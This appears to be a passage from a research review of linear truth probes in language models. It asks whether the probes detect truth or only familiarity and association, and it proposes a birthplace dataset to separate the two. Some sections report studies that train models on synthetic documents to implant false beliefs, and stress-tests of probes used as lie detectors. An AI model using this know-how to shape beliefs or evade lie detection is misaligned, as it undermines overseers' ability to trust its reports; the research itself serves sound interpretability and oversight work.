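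The answer also depends on the layer. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and it performed well only in the middle layers. An early-layer probe can therefore score very well on affirmative statements while detecting something, such as association, whose relation to truth reverses under negation.

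Poulis and colleagues measured this change by splitting the variation due to truth into a part that reverses when a statement is negated and a part that does not. At layer 7, the reversing part accounted for about 38% of the variation and the stable part for about 10%. Each accounted for about 33% at layer 12, and the stable part dominated in later layers. Bürger and colleagues had studied this model family at layer 12, so the two-dimensional representation they described may be a stage in the model's processing.

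*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found both kinds of information at once in Llama 2. It compared four versions of each city statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and looked for directions that separated them. The first direction separated true from false statements, the second separated statements by whether the claim would be true without the "not", and the third separated them by whether they contained "not". The three directions were perpendicular. A probe for association would look like the second direction, so a model can contain such a feature separately from its truth direction.

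Bürger and colleagues tested a probe across a much larger change of setting, training it on simple affirmative and negated statements and then using it to detect lies that a model told in 52 realistic scenarios. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression trained on the same kind of statements. When a reader asked whether their general truth direction might be a combination of other features, they replied that they couldn't rule this out, because they couldn't test every possible change in the data.

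*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found similar limits in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, worked well on the others, but probes trained on sycophantic answers, in which a model defers to a mistaken user, did not. Probes trained on another kind of lie did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.28. However, a probe trained on all of the datasets worked well on each. A common direction can therefore exist even when training a probe on a single dataset does not reveal it. Poulis and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study that trained on more than 40 datasets.

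### Transfer from known facts to known facts

All this makes it unlikely that the probes simply detect familiarity. It doesn't show that they would work on unfamiliar entities, because the datasets contain few facts that the models haven't learned. Statements about cities, common Spanish words and number comparisons differ in topic and form, but a large model can correctly classify nearly all of these statements as true or false. Bürger and colleagues define lying as knowingly producing a false statement, so the lies they study also concern facts that the model has learned.

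Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. Height is a great advantage in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it may correlate only weakly with points scored. If two quantities have a correlation of r in the whole population, and a sample covers only a fraction u of the usual spread in one of them, the expected correlation in the sample is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

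The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter at every level of familiarity. Suppose familiarity correlates at 0.6 with how clearly a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. In a dataset with a fifth of the usual spread in familiarity, the correlation would fall to about 0.15. A researcher with only that dataset might reasonably conclude that familiarity hardly matters.

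In the toy model, familiarity sets the strength of the truth signal. If the signal-to-noise ratio is between 1.5 and 2.5 in every standard dataset, a probe with the right direction would be 93% to 99% accurate on all of them. The same probe would be only 60% accurate on obscure entities with a ratio of 0.25. Testing transfer between the standard datasets would not reveal this drop, however different their topics were.

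Marks and Tegmark chose well-known facts on purpose, so the familiarity of their data isn't a design mistake. It becomes a problem when someone uses their results to predict how a probe will behave on facts in general.

A truth direction may also work best on facts that a model has learned well. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, toy networks memorised individual facts within a few training steps, but took much longer to learn to separate true from false statements along a line. If large models learn in the same order, the direction forms from facts that the model has already memorised, and it may not work for facts that the model has barely learned.

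A few datasets extend beyond well-known facts. Vicidomini asked 14 small models to complete 200 CounterFact prompts, and they got between 26% and 42% right, which is probably an underestimate. Within the Qwen2.5 family, recall and the clarity of the truth signal both rose with model size. The models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters recalled 28%, 32% and 38% of the facts, and a single truth direction had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.79 and 0.83, respectively.

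Factors other than recall also affect AUROC. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B recalled slightly fewer facts than the base version (34% vs. 36%) but had a higher AUROC (0.88 vs. 0.78). Vicidomini fitted each direction to CounterFact itself, so these figures measure how clearly truth appears in the activations rather than how well a probe transfers.

Bhandari and colleagues come closer to testing transfer to tail entities. They trained probes on three small models' answers to trivia questions and tested them on two other sets of questions, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA includes many obscure subjects. Their non-linear probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, with lower scores on PopQA for all three models.

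Another test in Gemma-2-2B limited the probe to the directions along which the trivia activations varied most. With 32 of the 2,304 directions, the probe kept 86% of its advantage over guessing on HaluEval but only 26% on PopQA. The information that helps with obscure subjects may therefore lie partly in directions that matter little for common ones. If so, a probe trained on famous entities could miss truth information that the model has.

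However, the results for linear probes were less consistent. In Llama-3.2-3B, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.63 on HaluEval and 0.65 on PopQA. In Qwen2.5-3B, the difference-in-means probe reached 0.67 on both. The better linear probes lost most of their accuracy on PopQA only in Gemma. The PopQA labels are also less reliable, because the models often asked for clarification instead of answering, and the automatic scoring counted this as wrong. These results are too mixed to show that transfer generally fails for tail entities, and they concern answers the models wrote rather than balanced statements.

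### Truth and common belief

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't use their uncontroversial statements to separate truth from related features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable", and that they don't try to separate true statements from those that educated people believe. They do claim to have separated truth from what is likely to appear in training text, and the results on negated statements support this.

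Common belief is harder to rule out than association because its correlation with truth doesn't reverse when statements are negated. People who believe that Paris is in France also believe that Paris is not in Peru. A common belief also doesn't have to appear often in text. Few people have read that seventy-four is larger than sixty-one, but almost anyone would agree. A probe that detected what most people would accept could therefore transfer from numbers to Spanish words, from sums to cities, and from any of these to negated statements.

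*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found nearly perpendicular directions for truth and past beliefs, which suggests that models represent the two separately. But people no longer hold those beliefs, so a direction for what people accept today could still classify every statement in the standard datasets the same way as the truth direction.

Restricting datasets to well-known facts makes it even harder to separate truth from common belief. Most people have no belief about where Tiztoutine is, for example, though it is in Morocco. Statements about such places could help if the model has learned where they are, but the usual selection rules exclude most of them.

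## Do truth probes catch false statements about famous entities?

Truth probes usually catch a false statement that gives a famous subject a random object, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They do worse when the false object is plausible, and they miss many of the mistakes that a model makes by relying on a strong association. Some of these failures may not be the probe's fault, because a model can represent a false statement about a famous subject as true.

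### Why random errors are easy

A probe can reject the statement that Baghdad is in China by detecting either that it is false or that its subject and object are only weakly associated. In "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", the association is strong, so a probe can reject the statement only by detecting that it is false. The Obama statement is also closer to the mistakes that models make. Models hardly ever write that Baghdad is in China, so rejecting that statement is weak evidence of how a probe would do on real output.

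Other kinds of detector also detect large errors more easily. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) grades wrong answers by severity and tests several scores computed directly from a model's internal states, without training a probe. Every score detected severe errors better than mild ones.

A probe can reject a false statement only if the model has learned the right answer, but models often make mistakes even when they have learned the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models answered questions about scientists by choosing between two candidates. For each item, the models also answered separate questions about the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that supported the right one. One version of Claude answered both of these correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose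 the wrong candidate in 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors. A truth probe might catch such errors, because the model has the relevant facts even though it failed to use them.

### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

In a study first posted in October 2025, Cheang and colleagues tested probes on models' own mistakes. They turned 12,293 Wikidata facts about people into unfinished sentences, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is", for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete. The facts cover only fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, so the claim about Obama and Chicago illustrates the argument but was not tested. Cheang and colleagues left out relations such as citizenship because a model can often guess the answer from the person's name.

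To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the subject's name, so that later tokens could not draw on it, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If P and Q are the probabilities of the possible next tokens before and after blocking, and M is their average, the change is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when blocking makes no difference and largest when P and Q have no likely tokens in common. Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer an associated error if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and an unassociated error otherwise.

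| Type of answer | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 (29%) | 3,354 (27%) |
| Associated error | 1,406 (11%) | 1,284 (10%) |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 (60%) | 7,655 (62%) |

The method measures whether an answer depends on the subject, but doesn't check whether any text links the subject with the wrong object. If a model predicted a father's surname from his daughter's, its answer would also depend heavily on her name, and the method could count a mistake as an associated error.

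Because of the threshold, every associated error also depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, which makes the two look alike in this respect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their attention results unsurprising. As a further check, they corrupted the activations over the subject and over the last token. Both changes strongly affected the model's predictions for correct answers and associated errors, but affected unassociated errors less.

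Associated errors were more common for famous subjects. Among LLaMA's answers about the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. For the most viewed third, 52% of the answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Even for this group, only about 29% of the errors were associated (14% out of 48%). A model often has nothing useful stored about a famous person's mother or spouse.

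Unassociated errors also have distinctive activations. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between the last-token activations of different unassociated errors was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors. Cheang and colleagues argue that when little information about the subject reaches the end of the sentence, the activations there mostly reflect the template, which is the same for every subject. A probe can then find wrong answers by detecting that the model has retrieved very little.

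### Probes on a model's own answers

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes to distinguish correct answers from each type of error, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers each time. The table shows the probes' AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B and those of two simple scores.

| Score | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
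| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views contain no information about the answer, but they alone nearly match the probes on unassociated errors because the model's answers about famous people are more often correct. A high AUROC on a model's own answers is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth. The result doesn't show that probes trained on balanced statements about cities detect familiarity, since page views could not predict truth in a balanced dataset.

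An overall score can hide the weakness on associated errors. About 84% of LLaMA's errors were unassociated. If a probe had the AUROCs in the top row on a natural mix of errors, its overall AUROC would be

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89

which looks like good performance. In practice, training one probe on both types lowered its AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

The last-token probe still did better than chance on associated errors (95% confidence interval for AUROC: 0.66 to 0.72), while page views and answer probability did not. The activations therefore contain some information about correctness that neither of these scores captures, but too little to be of much practical use. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged 7.5%. Mistral had a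 similar gap, with last-token AUROCs of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones.

These probes had a harder task than a probe applied to a complete statement. Cheang and colleagues use "last token" to mean the end of the unfinished sentence, just before the model answers. If their probe used the activations there, it could not compare a stated object with the model's stored information about the subject. A probe applied at the end of "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" might do better.

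The model may also have believed many of the wrong answers. Cheang and colleagues did not check whether it could give the right father or spouse when asked in another way. If it could not, a probe that perfectly detected what the model takes to be true would still classify the wrong answer as true. Their results could mean that activations mainly reflect recall, or that activations reflect belief and some of the model's beliefs are false.

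Training a model to refuse had the same problem. After refusal training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused to answer 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of questions of that type.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) supports the role of association with a more direct measure, which is how often the entities in a factual question and its answer occur together. As co-occurrence increased, models became more confident and gave the same answer more consistently over ten attempts, even when they were wrong. Every detection method in the study got worse, and most were barely better than guessing in the group of questions with the highest co-occurrence.

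Changing the question may make some of these errors easier to catch. According to *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a model can have the right information about an entity but retrieve other information that it links more strongly to that entity. Altering keywords in the question was particularly effective at exposing such errors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But no type of detector was best on every benchmark, and methods based on internal representations did better on mathematical word problems.

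### Plausible false statements about cities and elements

Servedio and colleagues returned to written statements, where the researcher controls both the true and the false version. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on the original statements, training 20 probes for each of the five layers. At the best layer of Llama 2, the probes' average accuracy was 82.8%, which reproduces the original 83.0% almost exactly.

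They then replaced the random false values with plausible ones. For a statement such as "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", they tried every other symbol in the table and had the model compute the perplexity of each resulting sentence. For a sentence of n tokens with probability P, perplexity is

PP = P^(−1/n)

so a more probable sentence of the same length has a lower perplexity. Servedio and colleagues kept a fact only if the true sentence was among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model knew it. A false sentence qualified only if its perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one. They drew the final false sentence at random from the most plausible candidates. Tantalum's false symbol changed from Cs, which belongs to caesium, to Tm, which belongs to thulium.

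The limit of 1.1 is strict. In a 12-token sentence, the false version must be at least 1/1.1¹², or about a third, as probable as the true version. In many cases, the model gave the false version a higher probability. In Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset, by contrast, probability alone separates true from false statements almost perfectly.

These rules left few statements. The table shows how many remained for Llama 2 and the accuracy at layer 16 of probes trained on the original statements about the other topics.

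| Topic | Statements left | Accuracy | Change from the original set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 674 of 1,458 | 89% | −3 points |
| Inventions | 336 of 876 | 79% | −10 points |
| Companies | 326 of 1,200 | 78% | −9 points |
| Chemical elements | 118 of 930 | 68% | −1 point |
| Animals | 116 of 1,008 | 58% | −19 points |
| Average | | 74% | −9 points |

Training on the new statements raised the average only to 77%, so a mismatch between the training and test sets explains little of the drop. Some of the original accuracy evidently came from the false statements being implausible, especially for animals, where the random values had produced statements that zebras can fly.

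But the probes stayed above chance, and on cities they lost very little accuracy. A probe that used only the probability of the country would have failed on these pairs, so the result for cities is good evidence that the probe detected something else.

It is weaker evidence against association in general. Servedio and colleagues found that the models gave some objects low perplexity whatever the subject was. A false statement about a city could therefore qualify because it named a common country, even if the model did not link that country with that particular city. The link between Obama and Chicago is specific to Obama, and many of the new false statements may lack such a link.

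The filter for known facts is also less reliable than a recall test. If there are 100 possible atomic numbers, a fact can pass even when the model ranks the right number tenth. If a property has fewer than ten possible values, the top 10% is less than one value, so no fact about that property could pass unless Servedio and colleagues rounded up. The small number of element statements therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 knew so few of the facts.

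The two rules also conflict. If a model assigns a very high probability to Baghdad being in Iraq, no other country will be nearly as probable, so the fact has no false version that qualifies. The rules therefore favour facts about which the model is uncertain, and that uncertainty may account for some of the lost accuracy.

Azaria and Mitchell suspected that missing knowledge was the main problem for elements. If so, the filter should have raised accuracy, but it stayed at 68%. Harder false statements may have cancelled out an improvement, and a sample of 118 statements has a standard error of about four points. Some of the mistaken scores were close to 0 or 1. One probe gave 0.998 to the false statement that tellurium has atomic number 82, which is lead's. It gave only 0.113 to a true statement that mercury is liquid at room temperature and is used in thermometers and some switches.

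### Quiz questions that the model gets right half the time

Servedio and colleagues also tested sentences that the models wrote. They asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a collection of questions from 14 quiz websites. The model answered each question ten times, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, then trained probes on answers from 13 of the websites and tested them on answers from the fourteenth. The best average accuracy was 59% for Llama 2 and 58% for OPT.

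Subject familiarity was little help in telling true answers from false ones here, because nearly every question had both. These answers are therefore a fairer test of truth detection than those of Cheang and colleagues, where famous subjects had more correct answers.

But the selection of questions makes probes in general look worse. If a model alternates between two answers, its activations may not clearly favour either. The 59% applies to questions that the model answers inconsistently, and it could be much higher for facts that the model recalls every time. The test also can't show how a probe would handle a confident mistake, because it excludes questions that the model always gets wrong.

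One example close to the Obama case is about Roquefort, a famous cheese made from sheep's milk, while most cheese is made from cow's milk. A probe on Llama 2 gave 0.794 to "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" and 0.851 to the same sentence with "cow's milk", so it scored both as true and gave the false one the higher score. Rewording the true claim to begin with "The milk of sheep" lowered its score to 0.488, a larger change than making the claim false had caused.

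### False facts added by further training

Researchers can test the effect of exposure more directly by training a model on text that repeats a false claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B, usually adding one fact at a time. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They also tried simply asserting the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions.

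The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, and others misstated the outcome of earlier events, including a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas. Slocum and colleagues also included subtle technical errors and what they call egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

They trained an ordinary logistic regression probe on 200 true and false statements that assigned entities to categories such as "company" or "plant". They checked that it worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements, then applied it to the true and false versions of each added fact. For most facts outside the egregious group, the probe usually scored the false version as true and the true version as false.

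Subject familiarity can't explain this reversal. Both versions are about the same vote in Kansas, and texts about the real result are still part of the model's training data after the further training. The probe seems to follow what the model currently treats as true, which training can change.

The probability that the original model gave to a false claim was a better guide than the number of texts, and it predicted most of Slocum and colleagues' measures of belief fairly well (r² near 0.6). Forty thousand documents were usually not enough to reverse the probe's scores for egregious claims, while a persuasive prompt reversed the scores for many other claims without further training.

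Association could still explain the probe's behaviour. Training a model on documents about a Kansas victory for abortion opponents makes that outcome more probable to the model, and also makes the model treat it as true. If a false claim was already fairly probable, it would also be easier to make it more probable than the true version.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training a model on a false fact had an effect specific to that fact. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on documents about a different false fact. They then used a method that translates activations into words, rather than a truth probe, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words appeared less when a copy processed the false fact it had learned, but the copies still registered other false facts as false.

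When Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in the prompt of the original model, words about falsity became much more common in its activations, unlike in the prompt experiments of Slocum and colleagues. The two studies used models of very different sizes, and one used elaborate persuasion while the other stated the fact in a tag, so it is unclear whether the results differ because of the methods used to read activations.

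Training on invented documents can also have side effects on familiarity. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at distinguishing real entities from fictional ones such as the Ondari River. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) counts this as damage and measures it separately from whether the model accepts the entities the documents were meant to make real. A change in a truth probe after such training may therefore partly reflect a broader change in which names the model treats as real.

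Slocum and colleagues also looked for any direction that could still identify the added falsehoods. They added 20 false and 20 true facts to Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes on these and on 20 facts they had not added, leaving out one fact at a time for testing. These probes identified most of the false facts, including the kind that the ordinary probe had misclassified in the larger model. Adding true facts as well made it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting which facts came from the extra training.

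The successful direction may still have relied partly on style. Slocum and colleagues found that it overlapped with features for normal or expected things, and the invented documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. Even with this possible clue, the probes missed all the false facts about events after the model's original training data and three of the five about earlier events.

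## How can a dataset separate truth from familiarity?

A dataset could separate truth from familiarity by keeping the kind of fact the same, varying how well known the subjects are, and including false statements that pair a subject with a closely associated object. A researcher could build one from people's birthplaces, which Gekhman and colleagues class as hard to guess, unlike the country a place is in. They left birthplaces out of their study because an answer may name a city, a state or a country, which makes free-form answers hard to grade. Written statements mostly avoid this because the researcher can always name the city.

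### Sampling the subjects

The researcher takes everyone with a single city of birth in Wikidata, ranks them by popularity, and draws the same number of people from each decile (tenth) of the ranking. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* samples by decile to keep famous entities from filling its dataset, and birthplace is one of its 37 relations. Brzezinka's Polish names are also divided into ten popularity groups, but they don't come with true and false statements.

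Fame increases unevenly from one decile to the next. In the Wikidata sample used in *Beyond Questions*, six of the ten deciles would contain only entities with fewer than 20 recorded facts, and half the entities in the top decile would have fewer than 50. Most subjects in the standard datasets would probably fall in the top decile, so the researcher should divide that decile more finely.

Page views are nearly useless for ranking obscure entities. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular, then ranked the entities from the models' answers. This method needs no access to the training text. Among the rarest entities, the ranking had an average correlation of about 0.3 with training mentions, compared with 0.1 for page views. A correlation of 0.3 is still weak, so comparing the ninth and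 tenth deciles would mean little.

A famous person can also appear under an unfamiliar name. The dataset from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* includes the false statement that Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson is married to Mitzi Green. Hudson is the singer Katy Perry, who would rank near the top for page views, but far fewer texts use her legal name than her stage name. Researchers should use each person's most common name in text.

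Names should also have similar lengths. Tokenizers tend to split rare names into more pieces, so a difference between deciles could come from the number of tokens instead of familiarity. To prevent this, the researcher can use names of, for example, three to six tokens and take the same number of each length from every decile. The correct and incorrect cities should also match in length, at least on average, or length could help a probe tell true statements from false ones. Requiring an exact match for every person would be too strict, because it would exclude Obama if the tokenizer splits "Honolulu" but not "Chicago".

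### Six statements about each person

Each person appears with three cities, and each city appears in an affirmative and a negated statement.

| City | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" (true) | "Barack Obama was not born in Honolulu" (false) |
| Random | "Barack Obama was born in Tucson" (false) | "Barack Obama was not born in Tucson" (true) |
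| Associated | "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" (false) | "Barack Obama was not born in Chicago" (true) |

Every person has the same mix of true and false statements, so subject familiarity alone predicts truth with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Invented people can't replace the obscure ones in this design, because no statement about an invented person's birthplace would be true.

The random cities come from shuffling birthplaces among people from the same country, so each city ends as many random false statements as true ones. Shuffling within a country also prevents a model from rejecting a city just because it doesn't fit the language of the person's name. Spelling can still reveal the answer. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* dropped facts in which the subject and object shared a word, but a classifier given one statement at a time still reached an AUROC of 0.85 on people's given names.

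The associated city is the city, other than the birthplace, that appears with the person in the most training passages. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to choose false answers for testing whether a model would repeat a false claim from its prompt. The false answers were entities of the right type that appeared in the same passages as the subject, so Rome could be a false answer for the capital of France. Selecting by perplexity, as Servedio and colleagues did, can instead pick a city that the model rates as likely for almost anyone.

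Using associated cities as false answers introduces another bias. Many people move from small towns to large cities, so cities like London and Chicago will be false answers more often than true ones. A probe trained on these statements could learn to treat large cities as a sign of falsehood. The researcher should train only on birthplaces and random cities, and save the associated cities for testing.

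In the lowest deciles, a person may appear with any wrong city in only one or two passages, so the association is weak. To compare deciles fairly, the researcher has to record how often each person appears with each city and compare people who have a similar ratio of true-city to false-city counts.

These counts also help separate how well known a subject is from how well known a fact about it is. Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted a model's accuracy better than page views or mentions of either one alone. Within each decile, the researcher can use the counts to compare people whose birthplaces many texts mention with those whose birthplaces few mention.

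### Most obscure facts fail the filter

A probe can't detect whether a fact is true if the model contains no information about it, so the test items have to be facts that the model has learned. Few facts about obscure people qualify. Cheang and colleagues found a 5% success rate for their least viewed subjects. At that rate, a researcher needs 8,000 candidate facts to get 400 usable ones.

The tail facts that pass the filter will tend to be the ones with the most mentions in training text, which makes them more like facts about famous people than other tail facts are. Some will be lucky guesses. Suppose a model has learned 60% of birthplaces in the top decile and 5% in the bottom one, and guesses correctly for 5% of the rest. Lucky guesses then make up 3% of the facts that pass in the top decile but 49% in the bottom one. If a probe is always right about learned facts and right half the time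 about guessed ones, its accuracy would be 98% in the top decile and 76% in the bottom one, a gap of 22 points that comes entirely from the filter.

One way to filter statements is to ask the model whether each is true. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* did this to select facts for a related dataset, keeping a pair only if a small Qwen model answered "yes" to the true statement and "no" to the false one. Of the 575,922 pairs, 71,708 (12%) passed. Random answers would pass 25%, so the small model must often have given both statements the same answer. It probably guessed on some of the pairs that passed.

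### Repeated questions

A stricter filter tests the model on each fact several times and in several wordings. Calderon and colleagues test knowledge this way, with eight answers to each of their four questions. Such a filter removes many facts that the model has stored but can't retrieve. For Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning, multiplying the share of facts encoded by the share of those recalled gives a pass rate of 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. The model encodes about six in seven of the rare facts that fail.

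The filter therefore keeps the facts about little-known entities that the model recalls most easily, which probably overstates how well a probe works on such entities. Repeating a question also doesn't remove every guess, because a model that infers from a Kenyan surname that someone was born in Nairobi may give the same answer every time.

### Ranking the candidate answers

Ranking does not require the model to produce the answer. The researcher lists the possible cities, scores each one, and keeps the fact if the true city comes first or near the top. The score can be the probability the model gives each city.

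A fixed cutoff on rank would still remove a larger share of obscure facts than of common ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at questions that models had answered wrongly with at least 95% confidence, and measured how highly they ranked the token for the right answer. Its median rank was 5 or 6 for common facts, but for obscure facts it was 16 in one model and 42 in another. Keeping only questions where the right answer ranked in the top ten would keep most of the common facts and lose most of the obscure ones.

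Ranking by probability also spoils the comparison between the probe and probability. If the filter keeps only facts for which the true city is more probable than every other city, probability will perfectly rank the three affirmative statements about each person, and no probe can do better. The researcher could use different wordings for the filter and the test, but the two sets of probabilities would still be closely related.

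Gekhman and colleagues also ranked answers with a linear probe. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from three models and added the correct answer if it was missing. By their measure, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts, so selecting facts by repeated questioning would have discarded them.

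One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. The probe ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer. The birthplace dataset needs errors from association like this one, but a filter based on probability would have removed it.

However, filtering with a probe is partly circular. It keeps facts whose truth a linear probe can already detect, so another linear probe will probably do well on them. The filter also can't show that the model lacks the removed facts, since a different probe might have detected them.

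Since every filter is biased, the researcher should keep all items, record how each scores on each filter, and report results for several filters. A drop in accuracy that appears with every filter would be more convincing than one that appears only when the filter uses yes-or-no questions.

Gekhman and colleagues warn that a probe trained on made-up false answers may learn which answers the model is likely to give. If the model generates all the answers, the probe may instead learn whether the model knows the answer. To avoid both problems, they trained on questions that the model answered correctly, sampling more answers to each until it also gave a wrong one. They did not test whether either problem would have affected their results.

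### Training on famous people and testing on obscure ones

The researcher then trains one probe on the top deciles and another on the bottom ones, with the same number of statements for each. The test set contains no people or cities from either training set. Suppose the probe trained on famous people is 95% accurate on other famous people. The table gives three hypothetical sets of results for the remaining tests.

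| Famous-trained probe on obscure people | Obscure-trained probe on obscure people | Obscure-trained probe on famous people | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 94% | 95% | One truth direction, equally clear for everyone |
| 75% | 76% | 94% | One truth direction, with a weaker signal for obscure people |
| 75% | 92% | 70% | Different directions for famous and obscure people |

Testing only the probe trained on famous people would not distinguish the last two cases, because its accuracy on obscure people is 75% in both. In practice, the results may be less clear, because a probe needs more examples to find its direction when the signal is weak. The researcher should therefore also check whether extra training data improves the probe trained on obscure people.

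Accuracy in each decile should be reported separately for true and false statements. A probe with 80% accuracy in the bottom decile could classify 80% of each correctly, or 60% of the true statements and all of the false ones. The second pattern would suggest that the probe tends to label statements about unfamiliar subjects false. If so, a different threshold for obscure subjects could correct many of the errors. Results for random and associated false statements should also be reported separately, because good performance on Tucson could hide poor performance on Chicago.

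The baselines are popularity and log probability. Popularity can't predict truth in this design, but it may predict the probe's errors. Log probability is harder to use because obscure names are improbable even in true statements. *TailNLG* (2026) found higher perplexity for entities with few recorded facts than for well-documented ones. The researcher should therefore use only the log probability of the city given the rest of the statement, and compare cities for the same person. The most informative comparison is between Honolulu and Chicago, since both are closely associated with Obama but he was born in Honolulu.

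### How many statements does each decile need?

If a probe has accuracy p on n independent statements, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 100, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.04, or about 8 percentage points. Halving it requires four times as many statements.

| Statements per decile | Margin for one decile | Margin for the difference between two deciles |
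|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8 points | ±11 points |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±6 points |
| 1,600 | ±2 points | ±3 points |

With 100 statements per decile, a study could easily miss a real drop of eight points between the top and bottom deciles. Fitting a straight line through all ten deciles would reduce the margin of error for the total drop from 11 points to about 8, but only if accuracy falls steadily. Detecting a sudden fall in the lowest two deciles would require larger samples there.

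Six statements about one person also provide less information than one statement about each of six people. If the probe's errors on the same person have a correlation of 0.3, then 400 statements provide only as much information as 400/(1 + 5 × 0.3) = 160 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 6 points instead of 4. It is safer to have 400 people per decile after filtering, which also leaves 400 statements in each cell of the six-statement table.

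### What existing datasets and corpora supply

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* provides the closest existing dataset, and its results are encouraging. With a million labeled statements and test relations left out of training, probes that read every layer reached an AUROC of 0.82 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.94 in the largest. But these figures combine all the deciles, and some of the false statements are absurd. In one pair behind the related dataset, the Kentucky State Fair operates a Canadian warship. A probe could reject such a statement without using any information about the ship.

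The result for the smallest model also suggests that yes-or-no filters are too strict. The instruction-tuned version of that model judged only 12% of the pairs correctly, yet a probe on the base model ranked a random true statement above a random false one 82% of the time. Some of this difference may come from what the probe learned about plausible objects, but the activations probably also contain information that the model's answers don't reveal.

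Gottesman and colleagues provide the counts needed for the associated cities. They marked mentions of more than seven million entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained 12 models on the text. When they used these marks to retrieve passages about an entity, at least 97% of the results were about that entity. The share fell to 27% with a text search that ignored capitalization and included alternative names.

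However, these models are too weak to answer most questions about rarely mentioned facts. The largest has a billion parameters, and the models correctly answered at best about 7% of the questions in PopQA, compared with 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. Larger models in the set did better on common pairs but hardly any better on pairs that appeared together in fewer than 100 passages. The OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters are more suitable for probing, but researchers have to search their training text by name. A practical compromise is to probe these OLMo models, count passages that mention both the person and the city, and check a sample by hand for people who share a name.

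In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated truth from likelihood by showing models example questions with wrong answers, which made a false answer more likely than the true one. A probe trained on statements about cities and Spanish words still ranked the true answers higher almost every time, while several other lie detectors did little better than guessing.

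### The case for simple, famous facts

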